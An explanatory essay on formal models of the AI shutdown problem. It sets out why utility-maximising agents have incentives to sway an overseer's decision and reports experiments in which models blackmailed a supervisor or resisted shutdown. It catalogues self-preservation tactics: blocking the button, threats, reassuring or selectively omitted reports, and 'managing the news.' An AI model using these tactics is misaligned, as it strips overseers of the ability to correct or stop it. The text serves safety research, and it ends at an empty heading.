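# Incentives to influence the human overseer in formal shutdown models

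## The shutdown problem and the ways an agent can affect the human's decision

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that stops when a human asks it to, does not try to influence whether the human asks, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) gave the problem its standard form in *Corrigibility*, using a toy model with a shutdown button. They did not expect advanced AI systems to have a literal button, but they hoped that studying shutdown, a crude form of correction, would teach something about the wider property of corrigibility. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown, does not manipulate or deceive the people who correct it, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the damage, and ensures that any agents it builds are also corrigible.

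In this literature, an agent is anything that can usefully be described as choosing actions to do well by some standard. The standard is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of these numbers, each weighted by the probability the agent gives to that outcome if it takes the action. A policy specifies what the agent does at every decision it may face, given everything it may have observed by then. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. These definitions don't assume that the agent has feelings or a wish to live. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, tells readers who dislike saying that a machine "wants" something to read it as "acts like it wants".

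The overseer is the human who can stop the agent, and the shutdown request is the overseer's decision to stop it. In most of the models, the overseer makes this request by pressing a shutdown button. The model used by Soares and colleagues has three steps. First, the agent takes an action. Second, the overseer either presses the button or doesn't, and the agent observes which. Third, the agent takes a final action, which may be to shut down. The agent's first action affects the probability that the overseer presses the button. An agent that maximises expected utility works out what it would do at the last step in either case, and chooses its first action accordingly.

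### Five requirements

The overseer in this model has written down a utility function for normal operation, which may well contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. The designer's task is to combine the two into the function that the agent will actually maximise. Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the result:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
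2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises the utility function for normal operation.

They knew of no function that met all five. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, later offered a design and a proof that it meets them all. He also reports a case, from his other work, in which an agent provably meets them and is still less corrigible than one would like, so the list is better read as a minimum.

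The second and third requirements concern the agent's incentives to influence the overseer's decision. An agent fails the second if it would gain from preventing a button press, even if a safeguard stops it from doing so. Soares and colleagues insist on this because the obvious safeguard, a penalty for deception in the utility function, leaves the incentive in place. The agent then does best by looking for ways to change people's beliefs that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They argue that code that runs this search is dangerous even if the search finds nothing, and that designers should build systems that don't run it. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread.

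An agent should not have an incentive to cause a press of its shutdown button. If it seeks its own shutdown but has no access to the button, it has to give the overseer a reason to press it. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might deliberately do harm to convince people to stop it.

Not everyone keeps this requirement. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the button with a request that the overseer can make by any means. He also drops the ban on causing a request, since he does not assume that it is bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. His position has merit, because an agent that truthfully warns the overseer about its next step causes a request, and the third requirement, read literally, removes any incentive to give the warning in order to prompt one. However, he confines his version to circumstances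 in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, where an unnecessary shutdown is a minor concern. For an agent in ordinary use, the case of deliberate harm still matters, and a design that omits the third requirement does not address it.

### Routes to the overseer's decision

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a highly competent chatbot that maximises the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or it can open a new chat window after being asked. Both acts keep the agent running, and Carey and Everitt give the agent one decision before the request and another after it.

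Disobeying a shutdown request is easier to test for than trying to prevent one. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a method that takes recorded runs of AI agents, injects a shutdown request partway through the task, and records whether the agent stops. It covers six scenarios that resemble real interruptions, and the agent can check a signature to tell a genuine request from a planted one. Because the request arrives regardless of what the agent did earlier, a perfect score would show that the agent obeys, but not whether it would have tried to prevent the request.

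Before a shutdown request, an agent can interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Thornley's examples include disabling the off-switch, blocking access to the power source, setting up a decoy button, getting other agents to block the real one, and making copies that do not respond to it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reduces these to two actions, BLOCK and CAUSE, with which the agent sets the shutdown instruction to "off" or "on" regardless of the overseer's opinion.

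An agent can also leave the shutdown mechanism intact and change the overseer's circumstances so that using it becomes less attractive, for example through bribes or threats. In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Carey and Everitt add that an agent can make itself indispensable. If stopping it would do serious damage, a careful and well-informed overseer has good reason not to request shutdown, even though the agent has not deceived anyone.

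The remaining way an agent can affect the decision is by changing the overseer's beliefs. It can argue, reassure, warn, mislead, or leave something out of a report. For example, Holtman's simulated factory agent can divert production capacity into lobbying for a later button press. An agent influences the overseer by words alone when it changes the chance of a shutdown request only through messages, without altering the button, the overseer's circumstances or its own obedience.

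Some cases fall near the border of this last category. The blackmail reached the supervisor as text, but it had force because the model could carry out its threat, so it belongs with the changes in circumstances. Leaving a fact out of a report is influence by words alone. Deleting the log where the overseer could have found that fact is harder to classify, but it probably belongs with tampering.

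### The basic calculation

Let p be the probability that the overseer presses the button. Let R be the utility the agent expects if it runs on, and S the utility it expects if it stops. Before it does anything to influence the press, its expected utility is

(1 − p) × R + p × S.

Now suppose that some act lowers the probability of a press by d, from p to p − d, at a cost of c. The expected utility becomes

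(1 − p + d) × R + (p − d) × S − c.

Subtract the first line from the second and most of it cancels, which leaves

gain = d × (R − S) − c.

Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 2 if it stops, and the overseer is equally likely to press the shutdown button or not. The agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If a message lowers the probability of a press to 0.3, expected utility rises to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. An agent that maximises expected utility will send the message if sending it loses less than 1.6 in utility and no better act is available. With these utilities, the gain depends only on how much the probability falls, so lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 would also add 1.6.

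An agent can have an incentive to avoid shutdown without valuing its own survival. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online walk-through of the 2015 results, illustrates this with a casino. A gambler with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 can expect $55. If the casino cuts the large prize to $90 but raises the chance of winning it to three in four, the gambler can expect $70 and should take the offer. The higher expected payoff explains this choice without any dread of the $10 prize. Similarly, an agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown whenever continuing to run serves its goal better than stopping, as it does for many goals. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

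Whether the agent gains or loses from the reassuring message depends on which value is larger. If the agent gets 2 for running on and 10 for stopping, the message lowers its expected value by 1.6, while a message that raises the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.7 increases it by 1.6. Some proposals deliberately make stopping worth more. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) recommends building agents that aim at their own shutdown, partly because an agent with access to its own off-button would push it, so a dangerous new capability would lead to a stop rather than harm. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports a similar proposal from the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Without access to the button, though, such an agent can get it pressed only by influencing the overseer, which is the behavior Soares and colleagues worried about.

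If the two values are equal, the gain is minus c, and the agent will give up nothing to influence the press in either direction. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a compensating term that keeps the values equal. The 2015 theorems show how close to equal the values must be in a slightly different version of the calculation. In that version, the agent loses c only if it keeps running, because c counts as a loss only by the standard for normal operation, which no longer applies after a press.

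Suppose running on is still worth 10, the probability of a press is still 0.5, and an act that moves the probability by 0.2 reduces the value of running on by 1. The agent then does better by lowering the probability if stopping is worth less than 6.5, and by raising it if stopping is worth more than 11.5. Between those values, it leaves the probability alone. If the act reduces the value of running on by only 0.1, this range shrinks to between 9.65 and 10.15. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that the less an agent loses by manipulating, the closer the value of shutdown has to come to the exact balance. An agent loses almost nothing by changing a sentence in a status report, so a rough balance that would deter it from building a decoy button may do little to deter it from choosing its words to influence the human.

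Both values are the agent's own estimates, and new information can change them. Thorstad objects that a request to stop is evidence that something has gone badly wrong, so an agent that hears one should lower its estimate of the value of continuing, perhaps until stopping looks better. This objection is reasonable when the agent has already heard the request and is deciding whether to block the button. It is weaker before the overseer has said anything, when the agent is choosing what to put in its next report.

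### How the probability changed

The formula doesn't depend on how the agent obtained d. Soares and colleagues treat deceiving the overseers and physically stopping them as examples of the same kind of act, one that lowers the probability of a press at some loss to the agent. They warn that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new sub-agent corrigible, and so convinces the overseers that it is corrigible itself, meets the condition without manipulating anybody.

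Thornley's theorems extend the reasoning to agents that need not maximise expected utility. He gives his agent three options, called Leave, Prevent and Cause. He describes Prevent and Cause as challenges to human control over the button, but as formally defined they differ from Leave only in the probability of a press. He sees no simple formula for identifying button manipulation. So for the agent with values 10 and 2, cutting a wire, threatening the overseer, telling a lie and sending an accurate test result are each worth 1.6 if they lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.3, not counting any utility lost in carrying them out.

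Agents obtain d in different ways. An agent that cuts a wire can work out the effect from the wiring. A message changes the probability only as far as the overseer believes it, and an overseer who has done the same calculation knows that an agent with these values gains from reassurance whether or not the reassurance is true. The formula takes d as given, so it does not show whether an agent that can only send messages can count on a d above zero, or whether the results about buttons, and the remedies designed for them, still hold for such an agent.

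## Why an agent that cares about shutdown will try to affect it

The calculation with R and S assumes an agent that assigns a number to every outcome and maximises the average. Thornley proves three theorems that limit how far a designer can avoid its result by building an agent with looser preferences. The first two don't require the agent to assign numbers to outcomes, only to rank its prospects consistently in a few ordinary ways.

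### A state with three options

In Thornley's terms, a trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in an agent's run. A lottery is a set of trajectories with a probability for each. These probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong. The agent has preferences between lotteries.

The First Theorem concerns an agent in what Thornley calls a shutdown-influencing state. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects the overseer to press it with probability g (say, 0.5). If it tries to prevent a press, it expects a lower probability, f (say, 0.3). If it tries to cause one, it expects a higher probability, h (say, 0.7). If the overseer presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise, it keeps running. The agent's choice affects only how likely each outcome is, so trying to influence the press takes no time or energy and has no later consequences.

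A message can count as an attempt to prevent a press if the agent believes it will make a press less likely. An agent that expects the overseer to ignore everything it writes has no such option, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent that overestimates how persuasive it is does have the option, and will try to persuade the overseer even if it has no chance of succeeding. Thornley's definition also requires that nothing changes later, and some messages meet this requirement better than others. A lie that the overseer might discover next week changes what happens then. A slightly too optimistic summary that nobody will ever check comes very close to meeting the definition, closer than cutting a wire does.

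### What the agent must be like

The theorem has six conditions, most of them weak. Under Option Set Independence, the agent's ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on which other options are available. Transitivity means that if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z. Better Chances means that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a correspondingly lower chance of Y. Under Backward Induction, the agent judges its current options by predicting what it would choose or get at the next step in each possible case.

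Another condition, Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, requires that an agent indifferent between X and Y also be indifferent to how a lottery divides probability between them. For example, the agent must consider a lottery with a 0.1 chance of X, 0.4 of Y and 0.5 of Z as good as one with 0.3 of X, 0.2 of Y and 0.5 of Z.

The sixth condition, Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, is the one critics of the theorem dispute. It requires the agent to be indifferent between trajectories that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states. Suppose that in two trajectories the agent discovers the same ten facts and the overseer never presses the button, but in one the agent also sends a message to dissuade the overseer from pressing it. An agent that meets the condition ranks the two equally. It may care a great deal about whether the overseer presses the button,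 but it doesn't care whether it tried to influence the press. Many people would fail this condition, because they would rather keep a job honestly than keep it by deceiving their employer.

### How the First Theorem works

Suppose an agent prefers running on to stopping, even slightly. Each of its three options leads to the same two possible futures, apart from the record of what the agent did at the start. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation makes that record irrelevant for individual trajectories, and the condition on shifted probability extends this to lotteries. So for this agent, running on after trying to prevent a press is just as good as running on after leaving the button alone, and the same holds for stopping. By transitivity, the agent prefers running on after any of the three options to stopping after any of them.

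With the numbers above, trying to prevent a press gives the agent a 0.7 chance of the future it prefers, leaving the button alone gives it 0.5, and trying to cause a press gives it 0.3. Backward Induction ensures that the agent compares its options by these chances, and by Better Chances it ranks prevention highest. Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action it ranks strictly below another available one, so it always tries to prevent the press. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers stopping always tries to cause a press.

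An agent that only slightly prefers running to stopping will try to prevent a button press as reliably as one that vastly prefers it, because in this state trying has no downside for the agent.

To be sure that an agent won't interfere with the button, designers must therefore be sure that it violates at least one of the conditions. Thornley sees little to gain from violating most of them. An agent without Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead, and one without Better Chances would hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Designers could perhaps train a useful agent to violate Transitivity or the condition on shifted probability, but he doesn't see how that would stop it from interfering.

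### Agents without a preference about shutdown

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference between continuing to run and shutting down. The Second Theorem shows why the obvious plan of building such an agent is hard to carry out.

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. If it is indifferent, even a slight improvement to either option makes the agent prefer that option. If it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a slight improvement may not create a preference. For example, someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music may still be unable to choose after the law firm adds fifty dollars to its offer. The Second Theorem assumes Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps, along with Transitivity and Option Set Independence. Under these conditions, an agent that lacks a preference between X and Y must be indifferent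 between them. By Transitivity, it then prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X.

Thornley illustrates the consequence with an agent whose job is to discover facts. Its run can be short or long, and in either case it may discover from zero to five facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. Because the agent ranks the long runs strictly, each short run can tie with at most one of them. So there are at most 6 ties, and in at least 30 of the pairs the agent prefers one run to the other.

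If this agent is indifferent between stopping now with three facts and continuing until it has four, it will prefer to continue once it expects to finish with five. Good news about its prospects therefore gives it a reason to avoid a press of the shutdown button. Thornley grants that the example is neater than reality, since a useful agent need only generally prefer more facts. The count also treats every pair alike, though a working agent will face some of these comparisons far more often than others. The theorem shows that ties are rare among the possible comparisons, but it doesn't establish how often a deployed agent would have a preference about being stopped, or whether the overseer would be considering a press at that moment.

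John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument that starts from the behaviour designers want. It uses revealed preferences, which are the preferences an agent's choices show, here through what the agent will spend resources on. Let A be an outcome in which the agent keeps running and does well, A− one in which it keeps running and does slightly worse, and B one in which the overseer stops it. A useful agent will spend at least a little to replace a chance of A− with a chance of A. An agent that leaves the shutdown button alone will spend nothing to shift probability in either direction between A and B, or between A− and B. If the agent were indifferent in both cases, A and A− would both be exactly as good as B, and so as good as each other. But the agent spends resources to get A instead of A−. Its revealed preferences must therefore be incomplete, meaning that for at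 least one pair of outcomes it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them.

This turns the difficulty into a specification of the kind of agent to aim for. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* also argues for incomplete preferences. Thornley develops the idea in POST, a rule under which the agent has no preference between runs of different lengths.

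An agent with no preference between running and stopping can still have a reason to influence the overseer. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of a press, a 10 per cent chance of running on to an excellent result and a 40 per cent chance of running on to a poor one. If it reassures the overseer when an excellent result is within reach, and raises doubts when only a poor one is, it might turn the 10 and 40 into 40 and 10. The overall chance of a press is still 50 per cent, but presses now happen more often when only a poor result is within reach. The agent's lack of preference between running and stopping gives it no reason to hold back, because the balance between them hasn't changed. A drawback that the agent would bear even when it stops could count against influencing the overseer, but sending a message may have no such drawback.

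### Patience and the price of a later press

Outside Thornley's special state, influencing shutdown usually takes time or other resources. An agent that spends an hour on the shutdown button has an hour less for its task. Thornley calls this a resource-preserving reason to leave the button alone, and his Third Theorem concerns how well such reasons protect the button.

For this theorem, Thornley gives each step of a trajectory a numerical utility, such as the number of facts the agent discovers in that step. Two trajectories count as equally good if they have the same utility at every step and the button is pressed at the same time in both. This assumes that the agent doesn't care how it behaved towards the button, except where that behaviour is reflected in the utilities. Thornley also assumes Option Set Independence, Completeness, Transitivity and patience, which means that the agent will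 sometimes accept less now to get more later.

Even a modestly patient agent should prefer finding no facts now and 101 at the next step to finding 50 now and none at the next step. Thornley supposes that a step in which the agent finds nothing is worth no more to it than stopping before that step. So the agent also prefers finding no facts now and 101 at the next step to finding 50 now and then stopping immediately. It will therefore give up 50 facts now if it must do so to still be switched on at the next step.

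The general result covers agents with any attitude to shutdown. A patient agent that prefers to keep running will, in some cases, sacrifice utility early to prevent a later press of the shutdown button, and one that prefers to stop will in some cases do the same to cause a press. An exactly indifferent agent will sacrifice utility to prevent a press in some cases and to cause one in others, because any worthwhile investment in the future ends its indifference.

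The amount an agent will sacrifice to avoid shutdown grows with its discount factor, γ. Suppose the agent finds 100 facts per step while it runs, and values each step's facts at γ times those of the step before. Running indefinitely from the next step is then worth 100γ/(1 − γ) facts today, which is 900 if γ is 0.9, 100 if γ is 0.5, and about 11 if γ is 0.1. Now suppose that an act today lowers the chance of a press at the next step from 0.5 to 0.3, and that the overseer will get no other opportunity to press. The agent will sacrifice up to a fifth of those amounts for this reduction, which is 180, 20 or about 2 facts. If γ is 0.9, it would therefore give up all 100 facts it could find in the current step.

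Thornley considers making agents impatient by training them with rewards that shrink over time. He finds the idea promising, but the more impatient an agent is, the less useful it is, and designers would have to ensure that interfering with the button always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. They might manage that for an agent that has to copy itself to another server. But an agent could add a reassuring sentence to a progress report by giving up less than a single fact, and even the agent with γ at 0.1 would do that.

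### Agents that seek their own shutdown

By the First Theorem, an agent that prefers to be shut down will reliably try to get the shutdown button pressed. *Shutdown-seeking AI*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, nevertheless proposes building agents of this kind. In their design, shutdown is the AI system's only final goal, and an obstacle stands in its way. The system can get past the obstacle by doing useful work or by developing an ability that its makers fear. In one example, the shutdown button is inside a safe with a cryptographic lock, and the operators offer access in exchange for completed tasks. If the system learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off.

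In one version of the proposal, people train the system to obey and then order it not to shut itself down. It can then reach its goal of being shut down by learning to disobey or by getting people to change their minds. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might manipulate, annoy or scare people into shutting it down. The possible objections they see are that the manipulation itself could hurt people and that people might give in so often that the system would be of little use.

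Goldstein and Robinson answer that if a shutdown-seeking system manipulates people into turning it off, the obstacle between it and shutdown has a flaw that designers can correct. For example, a system meant to make cute pictures of animals might produce disturbing ones so that somebody turns it off. Its operators would turn it off and build the next version to gain less from misbehaving than from drawing animals. They could do this with a slow shutdown, which reduces the system's computing power until it is nearly off and cannot speed up the process. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems mainly to test a development process, then deploying systems with ordinary goals, which would not seek to be switched off. They concede that the deployed systems would no longer shut themselves down if they acquired a dangerous ability.

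This answer works best when the operators can tell that something has gone wrong. Disturbing pictures are hard to miss, but if a system gets itself switched off by exaggerating a fault in a plausible, well-written report, its makers may believe the report and correct nothing. Threats are easier to notice but more dangerous, because learning from failure helps only if the first failure isn't catastrophic. Goldstein and Robinson point out that people who see the system attempting something drastic can always let it shut down. That would probably end the danger, but it would also mean that a credible threat gets the system the shutdown it wants. They leave open the possibility that nobody could design adequate obstacles for a superintelligent system.

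Proponents of rewarding an agent for shutting down accept the risk that it will manipulate its overseer because they think the alternative, utility indifference, would be harder to build. Utility indifference avoids the incentive to manipulate, but it needs an exact balance between the value of normal work and the value of stopping. A reward for shutting down is much simpler to specify.

### Teaching an agent to leave the button alone

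Designers would most naturally try to break the condition called Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. If they trained an agent to have an intrinsic aversion to interfering with the button, the proof of the First Theorem would fail. Thornley doubts that anyone could rely on such training, because the aversion might be too narrow or too weak. An agent that learned not to block a person's path to the button might still dissuade that person with misleading arguments, or hide whatever the person would object to. Training against each trick might produce separate aversions with gaps between them, and nobody understands these systems well enough to distinguish these from a general aversion. A weak aversion might give way when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

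Messages make the first of these problems worse. A person can usually recognise a blocked doorway, but whether a reassuring message is manipulative depends on what the agent knew and what it left out. And if the aversion covered everything that makes a press less likely, the agent would also avoid reporting true good news.

Thorstad thinks an agent might break this condition without any special training. His example is his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but prefers dropping it once it has heard the command. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything, while what matters for safety is what it prefers when somebody has asked it to stop.

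He therefore adds a step to the model in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. The request is evidence that something is wrong, so many agents that hear it will come to prefer stopping, an idea he takes from the off-switch models. The request also becomes part of the trajectory. For an agent that cares about respecting people's preferences, trying to block the button after a request is different from complying, even if everything else turns out the same. Such an agent does not satisfy Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

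An agent that changes its beliefs can still meet all six conditions. If it does, the First Theorem predicts that it will try to cause a press, because it now prefers stopping. This is one reason it matters that Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests. If an agent tries to press its own button after a request, it fails Thornley's requirements, but Thorstad can count it as a success. That is justified, because the agent's new wish to stop cannot have caused a request that the overseer had already made. An agent that respects people's preferences, by contrast, violates one of the conditions, so the proof no longer applies.

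Thorstad's target is the argument from the theorem to existential risk. He does not claim to have shown that advanced agents will be like this, but he holds that anyone who makes the argument must defend an extra assumption, that the agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. Thornley argues only that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad says that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it has less force against an agent whose training rewarded discovering facts and little else. Such an agent would learn from a shutdown request that people are unhappy, but that alone would not be a reason to expect fewer facts. Thorstad could reply that a real catastrophe would end most projects, including the discovery of facts.

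Thorstad finds the experimental evidence similarly inconclusive. In a study he describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2 per cent. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how they should shut themselves down. These results fit Thorstad's view that what an agent does depends heavily on what people have clearly asked of it. But in all these tests the shutdown was already planned, and nothing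 the models had written earlier could have prevented that decision.

### Influence before any request

Thorstad's extra step comes before the agent's decision about the button, but an agent can also act before the human has decided whether to ask, when there is no request to obey yet. Suppose an agent gets 10 for running on when nobody has asked it to stop, 2 for stopping, and −5 for running on after being asked to stop. Once the overseer asks, it stops, since 2 is better than −5. Before that, a message that lowers the probability of a request from 0.5 to 0.3 raises its expected utility by 1.6, as in the basic calculation. An agent that ignored requests and lost nothing by it would get 10 either way and gain nothing from the message. So an agent that obeys requests but doesn't mind how it avoids being asked has a reason to influence the overseer that a disobedient agent lacks.

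The argument that a shutdown request is evidence is weaker before the overseer has said anything, but it still has some force. Talking the overseer out of a request doesn't remove a danger that the overseer can see and the agent can't, so an agent that fears the same danger has a reason to let the overseer judge. If the agent has persuaded the overseer not to make a request, it also can't treat the lack of one as evidence of safety. But this reasoning holds only if the agent shares the overseer's concerns and thinks the overseer knows something it doesn't. An agent that is confident in its own assessment will expect a request to be a mistake, and might see a reassuring message as a way to prevent that mistake.

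Thorstad's own version of the problem, which covers only existential catastrophes, also requires agents not to prevent shutdown requests. His argument concerns agents that have already heard a request, so it does not show that agents would meet this requirement. He could say that an agent with real respect for people would also respect their standing wish not to be misled. That would rule out manipulation before a request, but the agent would need to recognise manipulation in all its forms, including selective reporting. Thornley doubts that anyone could confirm such a general aversion to manipulation by training.

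## Paying the agent to be indifferent, and a simulated agent that lobbies

An agent gains by influencing a shutdown request when it values continuing to run and stopping differently, so a designer can try to remove the difference. In utility indifference, the agent keeps its goals, and the designer adds enough utility to the futures in which the overseer stops it to make up for what it loses there. The agent should then have no reason to prefer one decision by the overseer over the other.

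### From a detonator to a shutdown button

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the slightest hint that it was turning against people. This precaution adds little against a capable AI, which would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But an AI that didn't care whether it blew up would have no reason to do this. If it did turn against people, Armstrong reasoned, it would most likely leave the detonator in human hands, because a simpler plan is less likely to go wrong.

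His method starts from a random event with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement, which engineers connect to the explosives. The designer groups the possible futures that share a history up to the event. Within each group, the designer calculates the average utility for each outcome, then shifts the utility of every future with one of the outcomes by the difference, so that the two averages become equal. Armstrong proved that an agent with this adjusted function makes the same decisions before the event, whatever the probabilities of the outcomes. The designer has to be able to edit the original utility function but doesn't need to understand it.

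Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because its probabilities stay fixed. He also wanted to avoid a technical problem: if the AI worked out beforehand that one of the outcomes was impossible, it would have to divide zero by zero to calculate the compensation. A human overseer, by contrast, decides whether to stop an agent based on how things are going and what the agent has told them, and the agent can sometimes predict that decision with certainty. Both differences caused trouble when researchers replaced the measurement with a human decision.

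### The correction term

Soares and colleagues did this for the shutdown button by adapting a technique from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). That paper concerns agents that learn their values from people and may therefore have a reason to manipulate what they are taught.

A fixed payment works only in the simplest version of the model, where the designer can set the value of shutting down equal to the best result available from normal operation. In other versions, good or bad news that arrives while the agent runs would make the two values unequal, so the payment has to change with the agent's prospects.

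Take any first action the agent might choose. Let p again be the probability that the overseer presses the button after that action. Let R be the normal utility the agent expects given that nobody presses, and S the utility it expects from shutting down given that somebody does. The action can affect all three. Soares and colleagues add a correction term, f, to the agent's utility whenever the overseer presses:

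f = R − S.

They describe this as a bonus and a penalty. The bonus, R, makes up for everything the agent would have achieved without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The penalty, S, cancels what the agent expects to get from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one. The agent's expected utility is now

(1 − p) × R + p × (S + f)
= (1 − p) × R + p × (S + R − S)
= (1 − p) × R + p × R
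= R.

The probability of a press has dropped out, leaving the normal utility that the agent expects given that nobody presses. The agent still shuts down when the overseer asks, because its first action has already fixed f by then, and adding the same amount to every remaining option doesn't change which is best.

The agent in the basic calculation got 10 for running on and 2 for stopping, so a message that lowered the probability of a press from 0.5 to 0.3 was worth 1.6. The correction term f adds 8 for stopping, which makes both outcomes worth 10 and the message worth nothing. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent won't give up any utility, however little, merely to change the probability of a press. Before the overseer decides, the agent acts exactly like one that pursues its normal goal and believes that nobody will press the button.

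### Managing the news

R is an average over the cases in which nobody presses, and a message can change which cases those are.

Suppose a project will yield 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with equal odds. If the overseer presses at random, half of the cases without a press are successes, so the agent's value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent instead persuades the overseer to press exactly when the project fails, every case without a press is a success, and the agent's value is 10. The agent's expected utility has doubled, although the project is no more likely to succeed and, if the overseer was already pressing half the time, p is unchanged.

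The extra utility comes from the compensation. When the project fails, the overseer stops the agent, and the agent receives the utility it would have expected if the overseer had not pressed. That amount is 10, because the overseer never presses after a success. Partial persuasion also benefits the agent. If the overseer presses after 70 per cent of failures and 30 per cent of successes, then 70 per cent of the cases where the overseer doesn't press are successes, and the agent's value is 7.

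An agent could bring this about without lying, by suggesting that the overseer switch it off if its project fails. A sensible overseer might do that anyway. The danger is that the agent would then choose worse projects. Suppose it can choose between a safe project worth 9 and a long shot that is worth 10 once in a thousand attempts and nothing otherwise. If the overseer has agreed to switch the agent off after every failure, the long shot is worth 10 to the agent, so it picks the long shot.

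Soares and colleagues illustrate the effect with a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. Building a tiny arm that presses the button on tails is worth 10, so the agent builds the arm. They call this a perverse incentive to "manage the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used to criticise evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. The agent acts as if committing to press the button after bad luck could prevent the bad luck.

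They also consider agents that can't build an arm and have no access to their button. Such an agent might commit itself to destructive acts after every disappointment, so that people stop it. If people tend to stop the agent after what it regards as very good news, it has an incentive to change that tendency. Both incentives violate the requirements not to cause or prevent a press, even though the agent would give up nothing just to change the probability of a press.

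Managing the news is a real risk with an overseer who reads reports, but it is impossible with Armstrong's quantum measurement, because the result is independent of everything that came before. Soares and colleagues thought the problem might be fixable and suggested replacing conditional reasoning with some form of counterfactual reasoning. One attempt at this, causal indifference, scores the agent as if an outside intervention had caused the request.

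A short online note, *indifference utility functions*, instead assumes that a press occasionally fails to change the agent's goals. The agent's compensation is the value it would expect, under its old goals, after a press that left those goals unchanged. If the agent persuades the overseer to press only after a failed project, the project is still a failure after such a press, so the compensation is 0. Persuading the overseer is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as leaving them to press at random.

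### No reason to maintain the button

Soares and colleagues found another failure harder to fix. They imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. It could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button, but under the correction term it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to do so.

This happens because f compensates the agent for any damage it does to shutdown. Suppose that leaving out the stop function raises normal utility by 0.1 but makes any later shutdown worse by 1,000. S falls by 1,000, so f, which subtracts S, rises by 1,000.1. If the overseer presses the button, the agent is fully compensated for the damage and still gains the 0.1. It would make the same choice however small the gain and however large the damage. The agent therefore has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour when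 it rewrites its own code or builds successors, which violates the fourth requirement. Soares and colleagues trace this to a conflict with the fifth requirement, that the agent otherwise pursue its normal goal. An agent that only pursued its normal goal wouldn't give up any utility to keep a button working either.

Carey and Everitt add that the agent has no incentive to make sure it receives the right instruction. This matters even when the agent can influence the overseer only through words. Suppose the agent discovers a fault that would lead the overseer to stop it. If reporting the fault takes any effort that the normal goal doesn't reward, the agent leaves it out. The omission makes a shutdown request less likely, just as a lie would, although the agent didn't omit the fault for that purpose. Nalisnick's lecture slides, *The Off-Switch Problem*, accordingly list among the method's limitations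 the need for a vigilant human who always inspects the agent's first decision.

### Compensation at the wrong time

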